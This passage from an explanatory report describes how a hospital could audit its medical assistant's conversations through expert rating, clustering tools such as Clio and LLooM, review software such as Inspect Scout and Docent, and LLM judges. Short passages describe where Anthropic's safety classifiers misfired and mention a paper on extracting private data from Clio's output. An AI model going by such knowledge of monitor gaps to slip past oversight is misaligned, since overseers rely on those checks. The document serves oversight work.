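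Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained. Some of it may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently on another day. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't show how often this would happen. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

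### Matching the remedy to the cause

A hospital has several ways to deal with a split, and each suits a different cause.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter items | Reviewers interpret the wording differently | The items leave out whatever is hard to define |
| Added context | Reviewers imagine different patients or facts | Reviewers blame the assistant for not using facts it never had |
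| Discussion | A reviewer overlooked or misread something | Reviewers defer to a senior or confident colleague |
| Majority vote or average | Random slips and day-to-day inconsistency | A well-reasoned minority view disappears |
| One accountable expert | Reviewers hold different standards and the hospital needs one | Nobody checks that expert's blind spots |
| Recording the split | Reviewers hold different standards that are all defensible | The hospital still has to decide what the assistant should do |

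The pattern of disagreements can show which definitions need tightening. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two student assistants labelled passages in which chatbots showed particular behaviours. When only one of them had applied a label, the researchers checked whether the other had given the same passage a different label, and they found several pairs of labels that the students regularly swapped. Definitions that overlap like this need a clearer boundary, or the team could merge them. But Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubrics can narrow towards whatever people can label reliably. If a hospital dropped "responds kindly to bad news" because its clinicians disagreed about it, its kappa would improve but the review would be less useful.

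**Giving reviewers more context** is the obvious response to the HealthBench result. A hospital can provide more than HealthBench's physicians had, because it often has the patient's record. All the reviewers need to see the same material, because the extra context will create disagreement if only one of them opens the record.

Discussion between reviewers works best when there is a right answer to find. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written note that should include an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A reviewer who missed the instruction will change their mind when a colleague points to the line. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough.

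Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can settle such differences. They argue that Expert C would have to give up a considered view to agree with Expert A about boundaries, and that long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." That seems right about the value judgement, but discussion could still have revealed the gap in the rubric and any confusion about the harm scale. To limit conformity, reviewers should rate independently before they talk, and the hospital should keep both the original and the agreed ratings.

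**Taking a majority vote or an average** reduces the effect of random error, but it can't settle a difference in standards. In the diabetes study, the ICC for overall quality rose from 0.27 for one clinician to 0.53 for the average of three. But if Expert A gives a reply a four and Expert C gives it a two, the average is a three, which neither of them believes is right. A panel of three psychiatrists with a majority like Expert C would fail most of the replies that a panel with a majority like Expert A would pass, so the choice of panel largely determines the result. A majority vote also needs at least three reviewers, and 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two.

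**Putting one accountable expert in charge** is quick and gives the hospital a consistent standard. It is most useful for policy questions, such as whether the assistant must remind patients that it is an AI. The hospital's lead psychiatrist could decide that once and add it to the rubric as a yes-or-no item for the other reviewers to check. However, the hospital's measurements may come to depend on that one person's judgment. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. The urologists' agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which of them provided the reference standard. A second expert should still label part of the sample independently, so that the hospital knows how different its results might have been with someone else in charge.

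When several answers are defensible, the reference standard can accept more than one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated how urgently people in short case descriptions needed care, on a four-level scale. Each case got five to eight ratings, and pairs of clinicians agreed 63% of the time. The researchers sorted the cases into 62 with a clear answer and 48 on the edge between two levels. For an edge case, they counted a chatbot as correct if it chose either level. This avoids penalising a chatbot for agreeing with a sizeable minority of clinicians, but it can also count a dangerous answer as correct if the less urgent level is wrong.

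Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before rating, so that others can see which standard lies behind each score. They also recommend more human oversight when experts strongly disagree. A hospital could send those conversations to a senior clinician, or have the assistant respond more cautiously in similar situations.

These remedies help little unless the hospital knows why its reviewers disagreed. It can find out easily by asking both reviewers to give a short reason for each disagreement, such as "missed the last message", "read the item differently", "assumed the patient was elderly" or "wouldn't expect this of a chatbot". None of the studies above tested this, but the first two reasons would point to discussion and more precisely worded items, the third to added context, and the last to a decision about policy.

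The results should also show how the experts split. In the rare-failure example, both clinicians flagged 2 of the 100 conversations, and another 8 got a flag from only one. Missed urgency affects 2% of the sample if counting a failure takes two flags, and 10% if it takes one. Across the hospital's 40,000 conversations a month, those rates would mean 800 or 4,000 failures.

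## How can software group and map thousands of conversations?

The hypothetical hospital's clinicians can read about 600 of its 40,000 conversations a month. However good their criteria are, they need software to learn anything about the other 39,400. One kind of program sorts all the conversations into groups and names each group, so the clinicians can decide which ones to open.

### Gathering evidence and building an explanation

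Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) studied how people make sense of large collections of information. Their paper, *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, defined sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer particular questions. A codebook is one such representation. Some data will fit it badly, and this "residue" shows the analyst what to change.

Pirolli and Card studied intelligence analysts in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* and divided the analysts' work into two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for information, filter it, read it and extract what matters. In the sensemaking loop, they build an explanation and revise it until it fits the evidence. Pirolli stresses in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (2006) that people move back and forth between the loops.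 For example, a clinician who reads three odd replies about blood thinners may suspect that the assistant ignores drug interactions, then go back to look for conversations in which it handled them properly.

Software mainly speeds up foraging. Pirolli and Card expected the right tools to reduce the time analysts spend on scanning, filtering and follow-up searches. They also hoped tools would counter people's tendency to ignore evidence against their own theory, but that seems harder. Pirolli reports on a program that helped analysts list competing hypotheses and try to disprove each one. People who used it considered no more evidence and came up with no more hypotheses than people who did the same exercise by hand. A grouping tool can find fifty similar conversations in seconds, but a clinician still has to work out whether they share a failure.

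### From transcripts to named groups

Many grouping tools follow roughly the same steps. A well-documented example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation in one or two sentences. The question might be "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
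2. A second model turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "asks about a swollen knee" lands close to "wants advice on knee pain".
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until little changes.
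4. A language model names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name fits the first set and not the second.
5. The model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so a reader can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of small clusters.
6. Staff with permission can open example conversations from a cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so the hospital's 40,000 would have cost about $20.

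Clusters make the conversations look more neatly divided than they are. K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, even one that resembles nothing else. Tamkin and colleagues note that conversations vary continuously and don't form well-separated groups, so the algorithm has to put some similar conversations in different clusters. In *Discovery-Oriented Faceting*, Li (2026) measured this in a collection of US government reports and found that about 37% of the passages were nearly as close to a second cluster as to their own.

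### What Clio hides to protect privacy

Anthropic wanted its analysts to learn from conversations without reading them, so Clio has four layers of protection. The model leaves private details out of each summary, and again out of each cluster's description. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few users. Finally, another model reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

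In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model made these judgements too, but it had correctly classified 98% of a separate set of test examples. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, challenges the claim that these layers are enough to protect privacy.

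The minimum cluster size can hide failures. If the limit were 50 conversations, a failure that affected 30 patients could disappear from the results. Anthropic's safety team runs Clio without the size limit or the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A hospital whose clinicians are already allowed to read the transcripts could do the same, and apply the limit only to results it shares more widely.

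### How accurate are the groups?

Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The main error was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several topics. This could be serious in a hospital, where a summary might omit the chest pain a patient mentioned after asking about parking and diet. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

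To test the whole process, researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. It matched 84% correctly in a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. But in this test the researchers supplied the list of topics, and Clio only had to match its small clusters to them. When Clio created its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

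These tests show that Clio is good at grouping conversations by what the user wanted, but not whether it can group them by the assistant's mistakes.

Anthropic has also used the clusters to find errors in its safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break its rules. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A hospital could compare an LLM judge's flags with its clinicians' ratings in the same way, if the clinicians had read enough conversations in each cluster.

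### A quarter of a million conversations, seen only in groups

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Clio to study how conversations went as well as what they were about. Anthropic ran their questions on 249,834 Claude conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The questions covered 17 features, including how much was at stake, who was in control and where the exchange broke down. The analysis produced 891 clusters.

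The researchers found what they call friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42% of those, the user and the model both contributed to it, typically because a vague request led to a misunderstanding. Clio also grouped conversations by how users responded to friction. In one cluster, users pasted in text that the model had been unable to open. In another, they changed the subject. Because the grouping was based on behaviour, a single cluster could include conversations about tax, software and health.

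Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, whereas Potts and Sudhof found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. These findings need not conflict, because one study measured friction and the other measured failures. A patient who believes a wrong answer about two medicines, for example, may feel no friction. Friction also includes ordinary requests for clarification, so 49.7% is not a failure rate.

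The researchers did little to test the labels. For each feature, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with a model's. The model matched 56% of the human labels at first, and they reworded its instructions until it matched all of them. They don't report accuracy on new conversations, so the 100% shows only that they had fitted the instructions to those ten. They also checked on 10,000 more conversations that the labels didn't all fall into one category, but that doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

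Shao and colleagues received only cluster-level data, so they couldn't open a conversation to check whether the friction in it was real. They acknowledge that this ruled out close study of individual findings. Hospital reviewers would need to be able to open the conversations, because "the user corrected the assistant" could describe a patient who caught a dangerous error or one who was wrong about the dose.

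### One failure, many topics

Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question in the first step affects which conversations end up close together. Suppose the hospital's assistant sometimes misses a referral by offering only home advice when a patient describes something a clinician should examine. Here are five invented cases.

| What the patient reports | What the assistant offers | Cluster by topic |
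|---|---|---|
| A mole has changed shape | Advice on sunscreen | Skin |
| Six weeks of hoarseness | Honey and rest | Coughs and sore throats |
| Blood in the urine | Advice to drink more water | Kidneys and bladder |
| Losing 10 kg without trying | A high-calorie meal plan | Diet |
| A two-year-old has stopped using words | A list of picture books | Child development |

If the model summarises what each patient asked about, the five conversations end up in five different clusters, where most conversations went well. Suppose 200 of the month's 40,000 conversations contain a missed referral, and they are spread evenly over 100 topic clusters of 400, so that each cluster contains two. A clinician who opens 20 random conversations from one cluster has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one missed referral, and would have no reason to connect it with cases in the other 99 clusters.

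If the model instead answers "What, if anything, did the assistant do wrong or leave undone?", all five cases could get much the same summary, such as "did not suggest seeing a clinician about a symptom that needed examining". The instructions should also tell the model to leave out the symptom, since a summary that mentions a mole may still be grouped with the skin questions.

The model will make mistakes. Suppose it identifies 140 of the 200 missed referrals but also wrongly describes 60 good conversations as missed referrals. The resulting cluster has 200 conversations, 70% of them real failures. A clinician who opens 20 should find about 14 real failures, which is plenty to recognise the pattern and write a codebook entry.

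The other 60 missed referrals are now grouped with the conversations where nothing went wrong, and further clustering won't recover them. The summarising model is in effect acting as an LLM judge, and it can miss whatever such a judge would miss. None of these studies compares the two kinds of question on real failures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Running both seems sensible, because the topic clusters show what patients ask about and the failure clusters show where to start reading.

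### Categories with written criteria

A cluster's name describes what its members have in common, but it doesn't give a rule for deciding whether a new conversation belongs. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLooM, a tool that proposes such rules. The paper compares it with BERTopic, a topic model, or program that groups texts and labels each group with keywords. On a set of social media posts, BERTopic produced labels such as "women, power, female". LLooM proposed "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with a question that anyone can apply to a new post: "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

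LLooM first condenses each text into a few short bullet points. It then clusters the bullet points from all the texts together, so a conversation about parking, diet and chest pain can contribute to three groups. The clustering algorithm can leave out a bullet point that fits no group. For each cluster, a language model proposes patterns that some of the bullet points share, and gives each pattern a name, one or two examples and a question. A model then answers every question for every text, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

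LLooM can repeat the process on texts that match no category, or only very general ones. These texts are the "residue" described in early research on sensemaking, and here software finds them. The user can also steer LLooM with a "seed", a phrase describing what to look for. A hospital might use "advice the assistant failed to give". Reviewers can then edit, merge or split the categories, or add their own.

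Across four collections, LLooM's categories covered 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic. Coverage is a weak measure, though, since one vague category could cover every text. In the posts about feminism, LLooM missed half of BERTopic's topics, including one on unequal pay.

A better test used texts that people had already sorted by topic. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, LLooM recovered 74% of those topics, GPT-4 Turbo alone 56%, and BERTopic 29%. On Wikipedia articles, LLooM did no better than GPT-4 alone, perhaps because the articles and their labels were in GPT-4's training data. The newest models might narrow the gap on the bills too.

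LLooM was less reliable at applying the questions than at proposing them. Lam and colleagues checked its matches against human labels and found a precision of 70%, meaning about three in ten matches were wrong. LLooM's counts are therefore rough, but its categories can still be useful. In one-hour sessions, two researchers each tried both BERTopic and LLooM on data they had already published papers about. With LLooM, one of them noticed that some political posts attacked the other party's positions, a pattern they hadn't seen before. That researcher also worried that seeing LLooM's categories first might affect their own judgement. To avoid this, clinicians could write notes on a few dozen conversations before looking at any software's categories.

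### Search and dialogue shapes

A clinician who already has a failure in mind may prefer to search for it. *Conversational DNA* (Lin, 2025) describes WildVis, a tool that supports text search and embedding search over collections of about a million chats. Text search finds the words the clinician types. Embedding search turns the query into a vector and finds the conversations whose vectors are closest, so a search for "coughing up blood" could also find "red streaks in my phlegm". A clinician who has found one bad reply can also use embedding search to find the conversations most like it, though these will tend to share its topic unless the vectors describe failures.

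Lin's own system shows how the parts of a conversation connect by drawing it as a helix, with one coloured strand for each speaker and a bead for each message. A short code on each bead gives the type of message, such as a clarification or an answer, and a line joins each reply to the message it responds to. The helix twists faster when speakers alternate more often, and widens when a reply refers to something much earlier.

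These links help find a particular pattern, such as an answer to a clarifying question asked several messages earlier. In Lin's test with 189 such patterns, using the links raised the share of correct results among the top five from 58.8% to 77.2%. The test used group chats in which people had already marked who was replying to whom.

For a hospital, the benefit is probably smaller. A patient and an assistant mostly take turns, so it is usually obvious which message a reply answers. If someone had marked which replies go with which messages, the display might still help reviewers spot a patient who asked two questions and got an answer to only one. The display can't show whether an answer was correct. Lin has not yet tested it with users, and describes its patterns as starting points for looking at the evidence.

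### How maps mislead

Clio and Conversational DNA can also show a whole collection as a map, with conversations or clusters as points on a screen. Similar ones should be close together, but flattening the data to two dimensions loses information.

Lin's map starts with 19 measurements of each stretch of conversation, such as the number of speakers and the length of messages. Its two axes retain only 44.4% of the variation in those measurements, so two stretches that appear close together on the map may differ greatly in ways it doesn't show.

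The information left out of the map may well include the failures. This kind of map, made with principal component analysis, uses the directions in which the data vary most as its axes. A yes-or-no feature found in 0.5% of conversations has about one-fiftieth the variance of one found in half of them, so a rare failure has little influence on the axes. Lin removes this problem by rescaling the measurements so that each varies equally. But the axes still mainly reflect measurements that rise and fall together, so a failure unrelated to the other measurements can disappear from the map.

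Clio's map reduces 768-dimensional vectors to two dimensions. Tamkin and colleagues use the map only for display, and form the clusters beforehand from the full vectors. A reviewer who circles a clump on the map therefore works with less information than one who opens a cluster from the list. Clio's display settings also pack similar points tightly together, which can make a clump look more separate than it is.

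Conversations can also appear close together on a map because of how someone gathered the data. Lin's map combines eight collections, and people had labelled the messages in some of them much more fully than in others. The share of messages with a known label is one of the map's measurements and contributes substantially to its main axis. Lin warns that a reader could mistake a dense region of well-labelled human conversation for proof that people talk more richly than AI systems.

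The same could happen in a hospital whose phone app records tool calls but whose website doesn't. If the summaries mention tool calls, the map may show two separate clusters, and a reviewer might conclude that app users have different problems from website users. Reviewers can check for this quickly by colouring the points by source, date and software version.

Sampling also affects the size of the groups. In some analyses, Anthropic's researchers drew random replies and then kept one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be selected. In others, they drew conversations directly. Longer conversations failed more often in the student pilot by Ojewale and colleagues, so sampling by reply could make a cluster of failures look larger than it is.

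The order of a list can mislead too. Most tools put the largest clusters first, so unusual material ends up at the bottom. Li instead ranked clusters by how much they differed from the rest of the collection. For patents and for works of literature, this produced the exact reverse of the order by size. Li tested the idea on documents, without users, so it may not help people find failures. A distinctive cluster may also be harmless, such as a hundred questions in Welsh about parking, while missed referrals may be in the most ordinary topics.

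Li's tool also shows a passage from the centre of each cluster, one from the edge and one from in between. Reading beyond the centre is a good habit for clinicians, because the central examples will nearly always fit the cluster's name.

### What rare failures require

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. It finds patterns that many conversations share, so a single terrible reply can't form a cluster. LLooM has a similar weakness when it works from a sample. In their main comparison, Lam and colleagues gave it about 200 texts at a time to keep it fast. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no examples of it.

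Narrowing the collection before grouping it helps. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic asked Claude whether each conversation related even loosely to politics or voting, and ran Clio only on those that did. Suppose eight of the hospital's 40,000 conversations contain a dangerous dose for a child. If filtering for conversations about children's medicines leaves 600, including all eight, the clinicians can read all 600 in a month without clustering.

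Software can also group parts of conversations. *Evalet* (2025) describes a tool that splits AI outputs into fragments and maps them by the function each serves in relation to a given criterion. A careless sentence about a dose could then appear beside similar sentences from other conversations, whereas a summary of the whole conversation might omit it.

Once the clinicians have found a single case, they can write a criterion for it and have a model apply it to all 40,000 conversations, as LLooM does with its questions. One example is enough to start this search, whereas clustering needs many. But screening questions, searches and criteria only find failures that someone has already imagined or seen. To find other failures, the clinicians still need to read some conversations chosen at random.

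## Which review tools work for people who do not program?

Once the hospital's clinicians have written criteria and narrowed down the 40,000 conversations, they need software to open conversations, ask questions about them and record judgements. Two well-documented tools, Inspect Scout and Docent, do this. Engineers built both mainly to study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as fixing software, with little supervision. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs, is unrelated to Duke's assistant of the same name. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* offers the tool to people who work on AI safety and security. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists Docent's uses as improving agents, training models and building better benchmarks.

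### One question in two tools

Suppose a clinician wants to know, "Where did the assistant miss an emergency?"

To ask this in Inspect Scout, someone has to put the question into a short Python file called a scanner. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* shows that a few lines are enough to name the scanner, state the question and set the type of answer. A model answers the question for one conversation at a time, so the wording has to change slightly, to "Did the assistant miss an emergency?", with a yes or no answer. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, someone also has to install the software, connect it to the transcripts, supply an API key (a password for using a company's model) and start the scan with a typed command.

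After that, the clinician can work without code in a viewer that shows the model's answer for each conversation and an explanation with links to particular messages. The explanation might be that the patient reports a tight chest in message 3 and the assistant suggests antacids in message 4. The clinician clicks on message 3, reads around it and records the correct answer. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* describes how the software then calculates the scanner's precision and recall from these labels.

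Inspect Scout can also search for specific words without using a model. Dubois and colleagues tried this on agents that had refused tasks, searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. It would probably do worse on missed emergencies, since no particular word marks missing advice.

Docent has an easier route, though its developer, Transluce, no longer recommends it as the main way to work. The clinician types the question into a search bar in the browser and clicks "Guided Search". A model uses some of the conversations to draft a rubric and generate plain-language questions about unclear cases, such as whether urgent advice in the last line of a long reply counts as a miss. When the rubric looks right, the clinician clicks a button to apply it to the whole collection. Transluce keeps the instructions online for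 people who already have rubrics.

Transluce's *Installation* describes the current setup, which requires a Docent account, a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, some typed commands and an API key. The clinician then asks the coding agent the question in plain language, and the agent writes a Python script. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that one step of the script selects conversations, another has a model answer the question for each one, and a further step can group the answers. The clinician can read the steps in the browser and approve those that use a model, but must ask the coding agent to make any changes.

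A clinician can use Docent without writing code, and a coding agent could write the Inspect Scout file too. Checking code they can't read is harder. In an example script from Transluce, a step named "Sample 100 transcripts" takes the first 100 in order of their ID. That is as good as a random sample if the software assigns IDs at random. If the IDs follow the date, the clinician gets the oldest conversations and can't tell from the step's name.

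Transluce also suggests letting the coding agent run its scripts without asking permission each time, which a hospital with identifiable records should probably not do. It seems more sensible for an engineer to set up either tool, check how it selects conversations, and leave the clinicians to work in the browser. Transluce invites teams to collect experts' labels in Docent, but its labelling guide gives the steps in Python, so clinicians may still need the engineer's help with labelling.

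Some of Transluce's advice is useful with any tool. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two things tends to find a difference even if there is none. A clinician who suspects that the assistant misses more emergencies at night should therefore have the model judge each conversation separately, then compare the counts of missed emergencies for day and night.

### Who has tried such tools?

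Published tests with domain experts are rare. Of the user studies in this section, two involved teachers (21 in one and 17 in the other) and none involved practising clinicians or lawyers. Clinicians and lawyers did try PolicyPad, but to write rules rather than to find failures. None of these studies compared how many known failures experts found with and without a tool. A hospital could run a small version of that comparison with 40 conversations that a senior clinician has already checked.

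The closest test comes from software. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked 20 people to work out why a coding agent had failed. Ten were developers, and ten worked in product management, design or data annotation. Each person saw three different failures. One came as a raw log, one with an explanation from a general chatbot, and one with a report from Joshi's own system. The report included a diagram of the agent's steps, an explanation and suggested fixes.

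| | Raw log | With a chatbot's explanation | With Joshi's report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developers who found the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical staff who found the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers' time | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Non-technical staff's time | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |

The rise from 42% to 89% covers only developers. Non-technical staff started much lower and gained more. With the report, they did better than developers who had only the log. An ordinary chatbot's explanation accounts for more than half of their gain.

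These figures need caution because the groups were tiny and Joshi both built and tested the system. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table of 32 failures lists one planning failure, while its discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%. The system put about one failure in five into the wrong category, and Joshi doesn't report how people did when an explanation was wrong. This omission matters because the system's report also raised non-technical staff's confidence from 2.1 to 5.6 out of 7. A clinician would probably gain less than these participants, since a chat with a patient is much easier to read than a log of code. The system may help most with the tool calls in a transcript, such as a failed booking.

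Readers can get lost in a long conversation even when they understand every message. Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026), in *I Need to Find That One Chart*, had ten data workers from one organisation return to their own AI conversations after at least a week. The conversations averaged 29.5 turns, compared with about 2.5 in the WildChat dataset. The researchers showed participants an outline, a more detailed list of steps and the full conversation side by side. The display had icons for charts and tables, and participants could filter messages by type.

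All ten people first needed to orient themselves and decide what was worth reading, and four looked for something specific. Everyone worked through the conversation in order, some in the outline and seven by scrolling through the full text. Six moved back and forth between the overview and the details. Five of those six also included notes in their summaries about how they had done the analysis, but ten people are too few to show that the overview prompted this.

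Half of the participants used filters. One hid recommendations, comparisons and fact-finding to get down to "just what I need". That is fine for someone preparing a presentation, but a reviewer looking for failures may hide the message that contains one. A language model assigned the labels behind the filters, and Gu and colleagues did not check how accurate those labels were. Reviewing patients' conversations would also be harder, because these participants were reading their own.

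### What a summary saves and hides

Summaries could save far more time than better navigation. If a clinician can read a summary in thirty seconds, the hospital's three clinicians could read 6,000 summaries in the time it takes them to read 600 conversations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the summaries leave out.

In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of pupils' conversations with a platform called Colleague AI. During the seven-week pilot in Washington State, 21 teachers used the platform with more than 600 pupils. Teachers rated over 140 summaries, and half needed no changes on any of five measures. About 90% were fully clear, but only about two-thirds were fully accurate, and about the same share were complete.

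The gap between clarity and accuracy is a problem because a teacher can judge clarity from the summary alone but has to check the conversation to judge accuracy or completeness, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Most of the faults were minor, since only four summaries got the lowest rating on more than one measure. Four of the nine authors work for Colleague AI. The pilot relied largely on what teachers reported, so it gives no measured figure for time saved.

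The summaries had particular trouble with very short messages and with pupils who were frustrated with the AI, both of which can help a reviewer find failures. For example, a pupil who writes "no" three times may be stuck in what Potts and Sudhof call a death spiral, and a reviewer may miss this if the summary plays down the pupil's frustration.

The platform also wrote reports on individual pupils. Several teachers noticed that when curious pupils spent their conversations testing what the AI could do, the reports tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra help. The teachers could see the mistake because they knew the pupils, but a clinician who reads a summary of a stranger's conversation can't check it that way.

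Liu and colleagues found that teachers most valued lists of the questions pupils asked most often. That fits a sensible approach in which experts use summaries to choose which conversations to open, then read the transcripts to judge whether something went wrong. Summaries used to find failures should describe what the assistant did as well as the pupil's progress.

### Does seeing the AI's verdict change the expert's?

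Many tools show the model's verdict beside the conversation, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this effect in an experiment whose plan the researchers had registered in advance. The 410 participants were crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, and they made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Suggestions from a language model didn't make the participants faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's.

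When reviewers' labels shift toward the model's, using those labels to check the model can inflate its score. In the experiment, this raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. On a subjective question, the shift itself isn't necessarily a mistake.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose a sample contains 100 missed emergencies and the judge flags 80 of them. Clinicians who label the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts find all 100, so they correctly measure its recall as 80%. If they see the verdicts first and wrongly agree with the judge on 10 of the 20 it failed to flag, they find only 90. The judge's recall then appears to be 89% (80 out of 90), and ten emergencies are missing from the reference standard.

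Clinicians may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, especially on something as definite as a dose, though the experiment can't show whether this is true. But the experts who tried PolicyPad accepted every rule the software suggested, so expertise does not fully protect reviewers from being swayed.

In Inspect Scout, a clinician can label a conversation in the plain transcript view before seeing the model's result, or label it next to the result. Meridian Labs calls the second way "very natural", because reading results leads people to form a view of whether the scanner works. Labeling next to the result is a good way to find out why a scanner goes wrong. To measure recall, clinicians should label in the transcript view before they open the results.

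### What a tutor's approval proves

Sometimes an expert's job requires seeing the AI's answer first. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. In some tutoring sessions, a Google model called LearnLM drafted every message to the pupil, and one of 17 experienced teachers approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it.

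The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without changes. After the trial, they reviewed the drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all drafts. They did not review the 2,691 unchanged drafts, which would contain any mistakes they had failed to notice. The 0.1% therefore includes only the errors that tutors caught and doesn't show how many LearnLM made.

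The paper also reports that 76.4% of drafts had "zero or minimal edits", which includes changes of one or two characters. Nearly all of these small changes removed or changed an emoji. In one, however, LearnLM had given the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. Software that ignores tiny edits would miss this correction, as it would miss a change from 5 mg to 2 mg.

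The pupils' results are better evidence that the messages were sound overall. After a session with LearnLM and a supervising tutor, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a tutor alone. The difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 12 points. This average can't rule out individual wrong messages. The setting was also favourable, because LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, whereas a patient's question doesn't come with a prepared answer.

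The edits are useful for finding failures. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%), typically because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who already had the answer. A reviewer who checked only the maths would have passed those messages. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. These percentages may be biased towards Gemini's classifications, because Gemini sorted the edits first and tutors then checked its categories.

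Many organisations have staff who edit AI drafts, and these organisations could use the record of edits in the same way. Heavily edited drafts are a good place to start, but reviewers also need a random sample of the unedited ones, preferably without being told that a colleague approved them. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new teaching methods from LearnLM. That was welcome here, but a reviewer who gradually adopts the assistant's habits may stop noticing the bad ones.

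### What to ask of a tool

The best-supported requirement for a review tool is that it lets experts record a judgement before they see the AI's, although the evidence comes from crowdworkers rather than experts. Other features have weaker support, but most are easy to add.

Both tools provide one such feature, links from the AI's explanation to the messages it relies on. These links would have been useful to the participants in the study by Gu and colleagues who moved between overview and detail. None of the studies above tested whether links make experts more accurate, but without them a clinician has to search the whole conversation to check one claim. For a missed emergency, the explanation should link to both the warning sign and the reply that did not address it.

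The expert also needs the surrounding context, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed more when information was missing. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest, which can be more helpful than reading everything. The model needs context too, but some tools leave it out by default. Inspect Scout removes the system prompt before questioning the model, so the model can't identify which refusals the hospital asked for. Docent leaves out metadata, such as the date or software version, unless someone includes it. An engineer can change both settings.

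Finally, the form needs "unsure" and "other" options. Some transcripts contain too little to judge, as Cohn and colleagues found with their tutoring excerpts. Inspect Scout's standard question allows only yes or no, and Transluce's *Search and clustering* gives Docent's default labels as "match" and "no match". Both tools let an engineer add other options. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category with a written explanation, because it can reveal failures that nobody had listed.

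The hospital should then count the "unsure" answers separately. One of Meridian Labs' examples converts "unsure" to 0.5, halfway between no and yes. With that setting, 100 "unsure" answers would add as much to the total as 50 confirmed failures.

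## How is an LLM judge built to choose what experts read?

Inspect Scout and Docent can have a model answer a clinician's question about every conversation in an archive, but somebody has to turn the codebook into a question that the model can answer reliably. In triage, the judge only picks conversations, and the clinicians decide whether anything went wrong in them. A missed failure is therefore worse than a false alarm, because a clinician can rule out a false alarm with a few minutes of reading, but probably nobody will ever open a conversation that the judge missed.

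### Reading before building

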